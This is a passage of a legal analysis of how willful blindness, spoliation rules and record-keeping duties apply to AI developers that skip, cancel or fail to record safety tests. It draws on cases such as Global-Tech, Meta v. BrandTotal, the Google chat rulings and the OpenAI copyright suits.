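Criminal law has a similar limit. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a lawyers' guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that a company that assists a crime is usually guilty only if it meant the crime to succeed. Prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings, but dropped the case four days into the trial. They convicted executives of Backpage, a classified-ads site whose staff had rewritten prostitution ads to disguise them. An AI developer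 that avoids learning how criminals use its model looks more like FedEx than Backpage.

For crimes a developer commits itself, the guide says that prosecutors can use willful blindness to prove knowledge and that recklessness may sometimes be enough. But juries can be hard to persuade. Indiana prosecutors alleged that Ford's executives knew the Pinto's fuel tank was dangerous and sold the car anyway, and the jury acquitted the company of reckless homicide.

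### Adding up what employees know

In a large company, several people may each know part of a danger without anyone knowing all of it. A federal appeals court faced this problem in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). The bank had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, but did not do so when a customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once. The trial judge told the jury to add together what the employees knew, so that if one knew part of the reporting rule and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved the instruction and upheld the conviction on 31 counts.

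Suppose an engineer at a chatbot company knows that a model failed a pilot test on drug questions, and a product manager who has never heard of the pilot knows that the company is about to release it. Under the reasoning in *Bank of New England*, the company knows that it is releasing a model that failed the test.

However, fragments of knowledge do not easily add up to the belief that *Global-Tech* requires, because neither employee believes that the released chatbot is probably dangerous. Even in the bank's case, the jury had to find separately that the bank had acted willfully, though it could infer this from the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties. Savage and McCrary describe collective knowledge as one of several theories that prosecutors use to avoid proving knowledge in the ordinary sense. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government use the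 theory to prove knowledge under the False Claims Act.

In California, a company owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent was responsible for the misconduct, for example by authorising it. A company therefore gains some protection when only junior staff know about a problem. But if executives keep teams apart so that nobody can put the facts together, a plaintiff could argue that this was a deliberate action to avoid learning them.

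### Four decisions at an AI company

Suppose Alder decides to test its chatbot on 500 drug questions after all. An engineer runs a small pilot first, the results are alarming, and a manager cancels the rest of the test.

Before the pilot, the managers put the chance of a serious hazard at 20%. A pilot like this one raises an alarm 90% of the time if there is a hazard, and 10% of the time if there is none. After the alarm, the chance of a hazard is

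(20% × 90%) ÷ (20% × 90% + 80% × 10%) = 69%.

The pilot's result raised a known risk to a level that a jury could call a high probability, although the Supreme Court has never set a numerical threshold for that phrase. If such pilots raised false alarms 40% of the time, the same result would imply a chance of only 36%, so Alder's lawyers would have good reason to challenge the pilot's reliability. The calculation also shows only what the managers should have believed. A manager who sincerely thought the result was a fluke was not willfully blind, though a jury might not believe him.

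Cancelling the test is a deliberate action, but Harris would have to show that the manager did it to avoid the answer. A message from the manager saying so would be the best evidence. The circumstances could also help, if the manager cancelled within an hour of seeing the results, with money left in the budget, and released the chatbot unchanged. If Alder had instead cancelled the test to run a better one, Harris would have no case for willful blindness. With good evidence of the manager's reasons, this example meets both requirements for willful blindness.

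A developer that hires an outside evaluator and withholds the relevant version of its model comes closest to what Pentalpha did. Suppose it gives the evaluator an older version with stricter safeguards, receives a clean report and launches the newer version. Access logs would show which version the evaluator had, and internal comparisons of the two versions might show that managers thought the newer one was probably dangerous. That evidence would satisfy both parts of the test unless the company had an innocent explanation, such as that the newer version was not ready when the evaluation began. That explanation would be hard to believe if the company had told the evaluator that it was testing the release version.

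A company that never builds the capacity to test will usually escape a finding of willful blindness. *Global-Tech* requires that a defendant think a fact highly probable and make active efforts to avoid the truth, and the company's managers may have no belief about any particular danger. Harris's lawyers could argue that a deliberate omission is enough to meet the second requirement. One ruling that the Supreme Court cited as agreeing on the two requirements concerned people who strongly suspected a crime but "intentionally failed to investigate". This argument could work against an executive who turned down a testing team because its findings might end up in court, but only if Harris could also prove that the executive thought a specific hazard highly probable. Without that proof, Harris would have to rely on what a reasonable developer would have known.

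A company that tells staff to report bad results only orally usually isn't willfully blind, because it has learned the results through its engineers. The instruction makes the company's knowledge harder to prove, but a slide or email containing the instruction would look bad to a jury. The doctrine becomes useful if executives tell engineers not to bring them bad results at all, because the executives may then be willfully blind to what the engineers actually know.

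### Proving a suspicion nobody wrote down

Pentalpha lost without any written admission because its treatment of the lawyer made no sense unless it suspected that it was infringing a patent. Skipping an AI test can usually be explained without any such suspicion, since tests cost money and delay launches. A plaintiff therefore needs evidence of what the company suspected, and the best evidence is normally a record, such as pilot results or a worried message. The doctrine works best against a company that began to investigate, wrote something down and then stopped. Companies that never run a pilot, or that train staff not to put their worries in emails, are safer.

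Plaintiffs can use published records in the same way. OpenAI issues "system cards" that describe how it tested a model and what risks remain. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026), which discusses the *Nippon Life* case against OpenAI, argues that the company's system card creates a contradiction the company cannot easily resolve. A plaintiff could likewise cite a frank account of remaining risks as proof that the developer suspected a danger before deciding not to test further.

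Lawsuits over GPT-4o show how hard willful blindness could be to prove. Ramakrishnan lists seven complaints alleging that OpenAI rushed the model's safety testing, and more have followed. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) directly alleges that the defendants "knew their product was dangerous". *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes an employee saying that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

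If true, the story about the party suggests that OpenAI did not care much what the tests would show. That might support a finding of recklessness, but it is weak evidence of willful blindness, which requires that the company believed the results would probably be bad and avoided learning them for that reason.

Both complaints also quote a safety researcher's criticism that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and Altman's reply that the company had "a lot more to do". That public exchange took place on May 17, 2024, four days after the launch, so it is weak evidence of what Altman believed beforehand, unless staff had already told him the same thing privately.

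The *Madison Askins complaint* (2026), filed in federal court over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, comes closer to alleging avoidance. It claims that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could produce dangerous outputs, including advice on violence and weapons, and reduced its safety testing in the months before the attack. But knowing that a chatbot could give such advice is different from believing that it very probably would. The Florida Attorney General, who is also suing OpenAI, alleges that the company knew of the danger and that Altman's conduct was "reckless and willful".

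No court appears to have decided whether an AI developer that skipped a safety test was willfully blind. These plaintiffs have good reason to allege knowledge or recklessness instead, because neither requires them to prove that OpenAI deliberately avoided an answer.

### Whether reckless ignorance should count as knowledge

Courts or legislatures could widen the doctrine by treating a company as knowing a fact if it was aware of a substantial risk and did not investigate. The False Claims Act already defines knowledge at least that broadly. Under the wider doctrine, a developer that never built a testing team could face the same consequences as one that cancelled a test, and plaintiffs would not have to prove why it failed to investigate.

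The current boundary is also hard to draw. Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringement* raises the question of how a "known risk" differs from a belief in a "high probability". In Alder's case the difference is between 20% and 69%, but real managers rarely write down such figures, so a jury would have to guess.

Kennedy's objection is stronger against this wider rule than it was in the fryer case. A developer that sees a 20% risk of a hazard thinks the hazard probably doesn't exist, so it seems wrong to say it knows the hazard exists. Every chatbot developer knows there is a substantial risk that its models will sometimes give harmful advice. If that counted as knowledge, a court could treat almost any developer as having known about almost any failure.

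The wider rule could also discourage companies from keeping records. Suppose a safety team lists 40 serious risks and has the money to investigate only ten. The list would be evidence that the company was aware of the other 30 and did nothing about them. A rival that never made a list would be harder to accuse.

A court could remove the incentive to keep suspicions off paper by asking whether the risk was so obvious that any developer would have seen it, whatever this one believed. In *SuperValu*, the Supreme Court left open whether this kind of recklessness meets the False Claims Act's knowledge requirement. Such a rule comes close to negligence, and it would be harsh to imprison someone for overlooking a risk, however obvious. The rule is easier to justify in civil suits, especially over well-known hazards that are inexpensive to test for.

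Ramakrishnan suggests penalties that would not depend on anyone's state of mind. A legislature could make a developer that loses an injury suit pay extra damages if the developer had not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent, independent experts to investigate such risks periodically. Harris could then seek extra damages from a company that never built the capacity to test, without proving what its managers suspected.

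## Spoliation and why it misses records never made

Suppose Alder does run the full 500-question test, its chatbot fails, and a manager deletes the results. Harris can now accuse Alder of spoliation, which means destroying, altering or losing evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. American courts can punish this severely, sometimes by deciding the case against the party responsible. Whether they would punish Alder depends largely on when and why the manager deleted the results.

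### What Rule 37(e) requires

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronically stored information, which includes almost everything an AI developer records. Judges rewrote the rule in 2015. State courts have their own rules, many of them similar.

The rule relies on an older duty to keep relevant information once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. According to the drafting committee's official note, reproduced in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*, a court should consider how much notice the party had that a lawsuit was likely and that the information would be relevant to it. A letter from Harris's lawyer would plainly start the duty, but a user's email complaint might not. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), a review of early decisions under the new rule, cites a ruling that "an equivocal statement of discontent" is not enough to start the duty. If Alder's manager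 deleted the results in April, and the company had no reason to expect a lawsuit until Harris fell ill in June, Rule 37(e) does not apply.

Once the duty begins, a company must take reasonable steps to preserve what is relevant. It normally issues a litigation hold, which tells staff to keep certain material, and suspends any automatic deletion that would destroy that material. The committee did not expect perfection. A company that loses files in a flood despite sensible precautions has not broken the rule, and a judge should weigh the cost of preservation against the company's resources and the needs of the case. A statute may separately require the company to keep a file. Some courts draw inferences when a company breaches such a requirement, but the breach alone does not prove that the company failed in its duty to Harris.

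The court then asks whether anyone can restore or replace the information. If an engineer has a copy of Alder's results, Harris gets the copy and the rule provides no further remedy. Alder might also be able to repeat the test if it kept the same version of the chatbot. A repeat test would recover the score, but it would not reveal who saw the original score before the launch.

If the results cannot be recovered and their loss hurts Harris's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", even if Harris cannot prove bad intent. The judge could stop Alder's engineers from testifying that the test went well, or let both sides tell the jury about the deletion. Alder might also have to pay Harris's legal fees for investigating the deletion.

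A court may impose the harshest measures only if the judge or jury finds that Alder acted with "intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation". The court may then presume that the lost information was unfavourable to Alder, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or enter a default judgment, which means that Harris wins without a trial. An engineer who deletes files to clear a full disk acts deliberately but without that intent. Harris could prove the intent from circumstances, for example if an expert user wiped a great many files and had no credible explanation.

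### Why carelessness is not enough

Before 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether negligently losing evidence could justify an adverse inference. *Rule 37(e)* (2015) counts five that had allowed it in at least some circumstances. Their approach placed the risk of a negligent loss on the party that caused it.

The committee rejected this for electronic information, mainly because negligence is not evidence of what a lost file contained. Suppose half of all drug-advice tests go badly. If companies carelessly lose good and bad results at the same rate, half of the lost results will be bad, and a jury learns nothing from the loss. If companies instead deliberately delete 60% of bad results and 5% of good ones, about 92% of the deleted results will be bad. Telling a jury to assume the worst about a careless company could therefore give Harris a stronger case than the missing file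 would have. The committee also thought that fear of severe penalties was making companies spend too much on keeping data.

That reasoning is sound but incomplete, because Harris is equally badly off whether Alder lost the file by accident or on purpose. The milder measures help him only if the judge can find a suitable one. The change also created an inconsistency, because it didn't alter the law on physical evidence. In some courts, a company that carelessly loses a paper notebook can still face an inference that it would avoid if it had lost the same notes on a laptop.

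*Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) shows how hard it can be to prove intent. Meta sued BrandTotal for collecting data from Meta's social networks without permission. According to the law firm Sidley's summary of the ruling, BrandTotal's software sent information to a debugging log that erased itself after 30 days. Some of BrandTotal's developers knew that the log contained users' access tokens, which were relevant to the case, but the company let the deletions continue for more than a year after Meta sued.

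Judge Joseph Spero had "little trouble concluding" that BrandTotal should have saved the log. The data could not be recovered, and the loss had made Meta's case harder to prove. But he found it plausible that BrandTotal had overlooked the log while preserving more obvious sources, so he refused to presume that the contents were damaging.

Spero still decided to tell the jury that BrandTotal had failed in its duty, and that jurors could hold the loss against the company if they found it had acted intentionally. He also ordered BrandTotal to pay 75% of what Meta had spent on the motion. He based the jury instruction on the court's inherent authority, although according to the committee's note, the 2015 rule displaces that authority in this area. The note does allow a judge to leave the question of intent to the jury, so he could probably have reached much the same result under the rule.

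AI developers keep many logs like BrandTotal's, which engineers set up to fix software and lawyers may not know about. It is easy for a developer to overlook one, or to claim falsely that it did.

### Delaware's lower threshold

Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many disputes between American companies and their shareholders, has a rule close to the federal one, except that it can presume lost information was unfavourable to a party that acted recklessly. In *Opinion Imposing Sanctions for Failure to Preserve Electronically Stored Information*, Laster (2024) applied this rule to Sarissa, a hedge fund, and its founder, Alexander Denner.

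A shareholder of the biotechnology company Bioverativ alleged that Denner, one of its directors, had bought shares through the fund Sarissa because he knew that the drug maker Sanofi wanted to buy the company. Denner received three notices telling him to keep his text messages, but later said they had vanished when he upgraded his phone. Sarissa's general counsel thought he had lost his own texts after dropping a phone in his swimming pool. Neither man reported losing photographs along with the texts. The fund's head trader had set his phone to delete texts after 30 days and never changed the setting. The missing texts came to light because two other Bioverativ directors produced 45 texts from Denner.

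Laster decided to presume at trial that Sarissa had traded on Sanofi's secret approach, and that the trading had tainted the sale of the company. He also raised the defendants' standard of proof for rebutting these presumptions to "clear and convincing" evidence, and ordered them to pay the shareholder's costs.

The head trader's conduct most closely resembles what might happen at an AI developer. Under the federal rule, the shareholder would have had to prove that the trader left the deletion running to keep his texts out of court. In Delaware it is enough that the trader knew of the danger and ignored it. An honest oversight like the one Spero thought plausible would probably not count as reckless, so Delaware has not returned to punishing carelessness. Delaware's rule would matter in a *Caremark* suit by shareholders against an AI company's directors, but it would not help Harris unless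 his state had a similar one.

### Google's disappearing chats

For years, Google's system deleted one-to-one chats after 24 hours unless an employee switched the history on. Google left that choice to employees even when a lawsuit put them under a litigation hold. In its "Communicate with Care" training, Google reminded staff that their messages could become evidence, and some employees moved sensitive subjects into chats with the history off. Three federal judges considered the practice in separate antitrust cases, and only one imposed a penalty.

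Judge James Donato heard the suit that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, brought over Google's app store. He heard witnesses and then found that Google had "willfully failed to preserve" relevant chats, according to a later order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024). In March 2023 he concluded that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the litigation, and he ordered it to pay some of its opponents' legal fees. He later told jurors they could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google. The jury found for Epic in December 2023.

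Judge Mehta criticised the same practice in his ruling on internet search, but imposed no sanction because none would have changed his conclusions on liability. He warned that a company that leaves it to employees to identify and save evidence "does so at its own peril". In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, ruling in a case about online advertising, wrote that Google's disregard of the rules on evidence and its misuse of privilege "may well be sanctionable". She saw no need to sanction the company because she had found it liable on the evidence that survived.

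Mehta and Brinkema decided their cases without juries, so they could ask whether the remaining evidence was enough. That is sensible in a single case, but it makes the penalty for deletion uncertain, which could tempt other companies to delete evidence. A judge may see no need to punish the deletion if the surviving documents prove the case, and if they don't, the other side may also struggle to prove why the company deleted the rest.

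Donato's sanctions concerned messages that Google employees had written and Google had then failed to save. None of the three judges penalised the company for what it had trained staff not to write. A developer could turn on chat history for everyone, teach its engineers to discuss bad test results only in person, and still comply with Rule 37(e).

### OpenAI's logs

The New York Times and other newspapers suing OpenAI lost the results of their searches of its training data in November 2024. Their lawyers said at the time that they had no reason to think OpenAI had erased the results deliberately. The training data survived, so the searches could be repeated. The newspapers, writing as the News Plaintiffs (2026), say they then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. They want OpenAI to pay for time their lawyers and experts spent on the inspection. When lost evidence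 can be replaced, payment for wasted work is about the most a party can expect.

ChatGPT's output logs are harder to replace. They contain users' conversations, and the publishers want them as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduces news articles. OpenAI was deleting some of these logs, such as those users asked it to delete. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the case, ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025). The order applied even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, refused to lift the order the following month, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

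OpenAI's duty to keep all new logs ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October, but the company still had to keep the logs it had already set aside. Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What "AI Discovery" Means* (2025) interprets the later rulings as confirming that preservation should be targeted and that companies need not save every exchange with an AI model indefinitely.

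The parties dispute whether OpenAI obeyed the order while it lasted. In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued in December 2023, and continued after Wang told it to stop. The two sides had agreed on a sample of 20 million logs. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI had to replace more than a million of these because it had since deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They also say that a company witness's testimony in April 2026 contradicted two years of statements that OpenAI could not readily search its data. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a lawyer for the Daily News who accuses the company of "hiding and destroying evidence".

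These are one side's allegations. OpenAI has told the court that the larger collections of chats it is accused of concealing came from the same pool as the sample. Many of the logs in the complaint are compressed, not deleted. The publishers call them unsearchable, but they might not count as lost if OpenAI could decompress them at some expense.

The publishers want the judge to find that the logs would have shown ChatGPT systematically reproducing their work, and to tell the jury so. They rely partly on Rule 37(b), under which a court can punish a party for disobeying an order without finding that it meant to deprive anyone of evidence. An early preservation order can therefore help a plaintiff considerably. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions in March 2026, when she ordered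 OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the parties were still waiting in early November for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide much of the case without a trial.

### Privacy and the cost of keeping everything

Wang's order affected people who had no part in the lawsuit. Someone who had told ChatGPT about an illness and then deleted the chat had good reason to expect it to disappear. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to "fight any demand that compromises our users' privacy". The company also told the court that laws around the world might require it to delete such data.

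The objection is serious, but the court limited the harm without giving up the evidence. OpenAI removed identifying details from the 20 million logs before handing them over. It wanted to produce only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' works, but in January 2026 Stein upheld an order to produce the whole sample, according to the National Law Review (2026). Redaction can also remove too much. OpenAI's first version of the sample contained 19 billion redactions, which Wang said had made the data unusable. The company produced a less heavily redacted version five weeks later.

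Privacy is a much weaker reason for discarding evaluation records. When an engineer asks a chatbot 500 invented questions about drugs, the transcript contains no patient's private information. Developers that test their models on real users' conversations have a better reason to delete those conversations, though they could keep the scores and discard the names.

Gross, in *A Safe Harbor from Spoliation Sanctions*, makes the older complaint that the threat of sanctions causes companies to preserve far more electronic information than they should, at a cost to themselves and to society. He wrote before the 2015 rule, which was partly a response to that problem. AI has increased the amount of information involved. The law firm McGuireWoods, on its blog Subject to Inquiry, advises clients to cover prompts, outputs and chat logs in their litigation holds, and warns that many AI services delete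 data within 30 days. A company that waits a month to issue its hold may have nothing left to preserve.

### The deleted book datasets

In 2022, OpenAI deleted two datasets, Books1 and Books2, made from pirated books it had downloaded from LibGen. Authors began suing the company over copyright the following year. Sterne Kessler, a law firm, reports that OpenAI gave "non-use" as the reason for the deletion and then claimed privilege when the authors asked for more detail.

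The authors had already obtained some staff messages about the deletion and also wanted those involving lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* (2025) explains that if these messages proved OpenAI infringed copyright willfully, damages could rise to as much as $150,000 per work. If they proved it destroyed the data because it expected a lawsuit, it could also face separate sanctions.

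In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the messages. She found them "likely probative of willfulness", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). She also held that the company had waived privilege over its reasons for the deletion. Stein (2026) reversed her the following February in *Opinion & Order*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ducks Order to Disclose Confidential Counsel Messages* (2026) quotes his conclusion that OpenAI "did not disclose material protected by the attorney-client privilege", and so had not waived privilege. The News Plaintiffs said in July that the authors planned a separate spoliation motion over the lost book data.

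That motion would depend on what OpenAI expected in 2022. If it had no reason to foresee a copyright suit, it had no duty under Rule 37(e) to keep the datasets, whatever its other motives. If it did foresee one, the harshest penalties would still require the authors to prove intent. The lawyers' messages might settle both questions, but after Stein's ruling the authors must argue without them. They do know that the datasets existed and roughly when OpenAI deleted them. If OpenAI had never kept a list of the books it used, there would be no deletion to investigate.

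### Destroying records as a crime

Federal criminal law can apply to records deleted before anyone sues or investigates. Under section 1519 of the U.S. Code, *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*, a person who knowingly destroys, conceals or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, confirms that the investigation may be only "contemplated". An executive who deletes the record of a failed test because he fears questions from the Federal Trade Commission could therefore be guilty before the agency has written to him.

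Congress passed Section 1519 in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had shredded documents about its client Enron. Three years later the Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction under an older statute. The Court noted that document retention policies are common, that they exist partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that a manager may ordinarily tell staff to follow a valid one. Section 1519 is broader than the older statute, but prosecutors must still prove intent to obstruct beyond a reasonable doubt, which is difficult when a company destroyed the documents on a routine schedule.

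The section covers bankruptcy cases and matters within the jurisdiction of federal agencies, so a manager who deleted a test only to defeat Harris's private lawsuit would probably fall outside it. The section also punishes false entries, so an engineer who changed a failing score to a pass to mislead a federal agency could be prosecuted. If she had never written down a score, she would usually have nothing to falsify.

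### Records that never existed

Spoliation law covers the loss of information that existed, but it generally imposes no duty to create any. A developer therefore risks spoliation sanctions if it loses a damaging test result, but generally not if it never ran the test or never wrote down the result.

Some invented figures show how this affects the incentive. Harris is claiming $300,000. With the failed test in evidence, he has an 80% chance of winning, so Alder's expected liability is $240,000. Without it his chance is 30%, and Alder's expected liability falls to $90,000. If Alder destroys the result and the judge tells the jury to presume that it was bad, Harris's chance rises to 90%, and the expected liability to $270,000. Let *q* be the chance of that instruction. Destroying the result then costs Alder

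$90,000 + *q* × $180,000,

which is less than $240,000 unless *q* is above about 83%. Even if the penalty were a default judgment for the full $300,000, *q* would have to exceed 71%. An adverse inference mainly gives Harris back the case he would have had, so it deters destruction only if the company is very likely to be caught. Legal fees, the risk of prosecution and the jury's anger all add to the deterrent. A developer that never made the record can expect to pay the same $90,000 and runs none of those risks.

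A short retention schedule falls between destroying a record and never making one. Suppose a developer tests its chatbot on March 1 and automatically deletes the transcripts on March 31. Harris falls ill in June, and his lawyer writes to the developer in July. The developer probably had no duty to keep the transcripts for him. If another patient's lawyer had complained about the same advice on March 20, the developer should have stopped the deletion, and Harris could argue that his own claim was foreseeable by then too. A company already defending many similar suits will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the next one.

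A company's reason for choosing a deletion schedule also matters. Rambus, which designs memory chips, adopted a document policy in 1998 while it was preparing to sue other manufacturers over its patents, and held "shred days" for its staff. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Rambus had destroyed documents when litigation was reasonably foreseeable. An AI developer that chose a 30-day schedule out of a general fear of lawsuits would be harder to penalise, because it would not be anticipating a particular case. The schedule would also make past safety incidents harder to discover. Anthropic discovered its January 2026 security incident in August only because it still had the transcripts.

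Now suppose an engineer runs the March test with logging switched off, reads the answers on her screen and tells a colleague that they were bad. Harris's lawyers can question both of them, but Rule 37(e) gives him no remedy for a transcript that nobody saved. The answers existed for a moment in the computer's memory, and one court has treated such data as evidence. In 2007 a magistrate judge in California ordered TorrentSpy, a file-sharing site, to start logging information that its servers held only briefly, but she declined to penalise it for not having done so earlier. A similar order could give Harris a record of the chatbot's behaviour from the date of the order, but it could not recover the March answers.

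Training checkpoints, the saved copies of an unfinished model, can be expensive to keep. A developer might save one every few hours and overwrite the old ones to free up space, and retraining the model might not reproduce them exactly. The developer is allowed to overwrite them until a lawsuit is foreseeable. After that, it has to take reasonable steps to keep the relevant ones, and what is reasonable depends partly on the cost. If each checkpoint takes up 10 terabytes and storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, keeping 1,000 of them costs $2.4 million a year. Keeping every fiftieth costs $48,000, which a judge could more easily demand in a large case. But a user like Harris is injured only after the model goes on sale, and by then the developer may have overwritten nearly all the checkpoints.

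## Duties to create records, and what courts presume when they are missing

Alder would face no penalty under spoliation law if its engineers had never saved the results of the drug test. But employers, doctors, accountants and banks have a legal duty to make certain records, and they can lose a lawsuit or pay a fine because a record is missing, even if nobody destroyed it.

### Unpaid minutes

In the 1940s about 1,200 people worked at a pottery in Mt. Clemens, Michigan. Before each shift they had 14 minutes to punch a time clock, walk to their benches and get ready, for example by putting on aprons or greasing their arms. The company's pay formula could credit a worker with 56 minutes a day less than the clock showed. Seven workers and their union sued under the Fair Labor Standards Act, which requires employers to pay overtime and keep records of hours. A court-appointed official recommended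 dismissing the case, partly because the workers had no reliable evidence of how long the preparations took.

In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946), Justice Frank Murphy wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that denying recovery to workers who cannot prove exactly how much unpaid work they did would "place a premium on an employer's failure to keep proper records". Under the ruling, a worker must still prove that she did work she was not properly paid for, but she needs only enough evidence to support a "just and reasonable inference" about how much. The employer can respond with evidence of the exact amount of work, or show that the inference is unreasonable. If it does neither, the court may award an approximate sum. The rule applies even if the records are missing because the employer honestly believed that the activity was not work.

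Suppose a meat packer earns $20 an hour and her employer's records show a 40-hour week. Her lawyers' expert estimates that workers like her spend another 18 minutes a day putting on and taking off protective clothing. Over five days that adds up to an hour and a half, worth $45 at the overtime rate of $30 an hour. The table compares what she would recover with what the employer would owe if it had timed her.

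| What the employer's records show | Unpaid overtime per week | Back pay for 50 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the 18-minute estimate stands | 90 minutes | $2,250 |
| 10 minutes a day | 50 minutes | $1,250 |
| 25 minutes a day | 125 minutes | $3,125 |

Courts usually double these sums. An employer that didn't time its workers pays $1,000 more in back pay if they change clothes quickly and $875 less if they change slowly. The rule therefore removes most of the reward for keeping no records, but an employer that suspects its own figures would be worse for it than any estimate still has a reason not to collect them.

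The pottery workers ended up with nothing, because the trial judge later decided that the unpaid time was trivial. After unions filed claims worth nearly $6 billion over similar unpaid time, Congress passed a law in 1947 limiting employers' liability for time spent walking and preparing for work. The law left the rule on missing records in place, and Coffield PLC's *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co* quotes the Supreme Court relying on that rule again in 2016.

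In the 2016 case, Tyson Foods had not recorded how long workers at its Iowa pork plant spent changing, so the workers' expert, Kenneth Mericle, analysed 744 videotaped observations, according to Orrick's *Supreme Court Affirms Class Certification and Judgment Predicated upon Representative Evidence*. He estimated 18 minutes a day in the cutting departments and 21.25 in the slaughtering department. Another expert added these averages to each worker's recorded hours. The jury awarded the workers about $2.9 million. As Justia's *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) explains, the Supreme Court let more than 3,000 workers rely on the sample together because each could have relied on it in an individual suit.

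Tyson objected that averages might credit overtime to people who had never worked more than 40 hours. For example, a worker with 39 recorded hours who needed only ten minutes a day to change would have worked 39 hours and 50 minutes. Tyson would owe her no overtime, but the average would raise her total to 40 and a half hours. The average would then determine whether Tyson broke the law, as well as how much it owed. A commentary circulated by the Cato Institute (2016) says the Court had never before allowed the inference to be used to establish a violation. Justice Clarence Thomas made a similar objection in dissent. Akin Gump's *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* notes that an employer may instead prove the precise amount of work, but Tyson had no records with which to do so.

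The original rule would do little for Harris, because his hospital bills already show how much he lost. He needs help proving that the developer was careless and that its carelessness hurt him. The reasoning in *Tyson* might be more useful to a large group of users. If a statute required a developer to log its chatbot's medical answers and the developer failed to, the users could ask the chatbot the same questions thousands of times and estimate how many people it had misled.

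### Treatment that nobody wrote down

Under section 630f of the German Civil Code, in the translation published by the Federal Ministry of Justice, doctors must record examinations, findings, treatments and their effects promptly, and keep the file for ten years. They may correct an entry only if the original wording and the date of the change remain visible. If a doctor fails to record a major measure that was medically required, or does not keep the file, section 630h(3) requires the court to presume that she did not carry out the measure.

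Suppose a surgeon says she checked a patient's blood clotting before an operation, but the file does not record it. The court will presume that she omitted the check unless she can rebut this with other evidence, such as a nurse's testimony or the laboratory's copy of the result. Altmeyers' *Patient rights act* explains that the presumption does not automatically extend to causation, so the patient must still show that the omission injured him.

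In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that an eye doctor's notes were not evidence that he had carried out the examination they described, because his software did not show later changes to them. If a similar rule applied to AI developers, test logs that they could edit without leaving a trace would not be evidence that they had run the tests.

Section 630h(5) requires courts to presume that a doctor's failure to make a medically necessary investigation caused the patient's injury. The presumption applies if the investigation would probably have revealed something that called for action and ignoring that finding would have been gross malpractice.

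A similar rule for AI would remove much of Harris's difficulty in proving causation. In the earlier example, the chance that a proper test would have spared him was only 48%, too low for him to win. Under the German approach, he would have to show that the test would probably have exposed the error, and that releasing the chatbot regardless would have been grossly careless. The company could not then argue that it might have ignored the result. It could still try to prove that a fix would not have helped him, but the chance of that was only 20%.

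Florida's courts developed their own presumption. Gregoria Valcin had a sterilization operation at a Miami hospital, and a year and a half later a ruptured ectopic pregnancy nearly killed her. A surgeon's note normally describes an operation in detail, but the note on hers was missing or too thin for her expert to tell whether the surgeon had been careful.

In *Public Health Trust of Dade County v. Valcin* (1987), the Florida Supreme Court reviewed a lower court's ruling that Valcin, the patient, should win automatically if the surgeon or hospital had deliberately left the record out. The Supreme Court rejected that penalty as a breach of due process, because the hospital would have had no chance to respond, but it kept a milder rule. If essential records are missing or inadequate because of the defendant's negligence, and this prevents the patient from making her case, the jury must presume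 that the treatment was negligent unless the defendant proves otherwise.

Under *Valcin*, the hospital has a heavy burden because it must persuade the jury. Some other presumptions disappear as soon as the opposing party produces credible evidence, as the Florida Senate's *Classification of rebuttable presumptions* (2011) describes.

Florida's courts have kept the presumption narrow. Silverman (2001), in *Anesthesiology Care Consultants v. Kretzer*, threw out a verdict for a girl who had developed a jaw disorder after sinus surgery. The only deficient notes covered her recovery, which another company was responsible for, so they could not have hindered her case against the anaesthetists. Her lawyers had relied on the presumption and called no expert of their own, and the court did not give them another chance to prove her case.

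Silverman also discusses *Brown v. Sims*, in which a doctor cleared a patient for surgery without writing a report. The doctor said he had no consultation sheet to hand, but he recorded the visit in a "little black book" so that his office could bill $75 for it. The appeals court held that the presumption did not apply, because the patient could make her case without the missing report.

Harris would face the same limit. He has his chat log and may be able to test the chatbot himself, so a court could decide that he does not need the presumption. The presumption would be more useful to the companion-chatbot user with depression, because that user depends on the developer's data.

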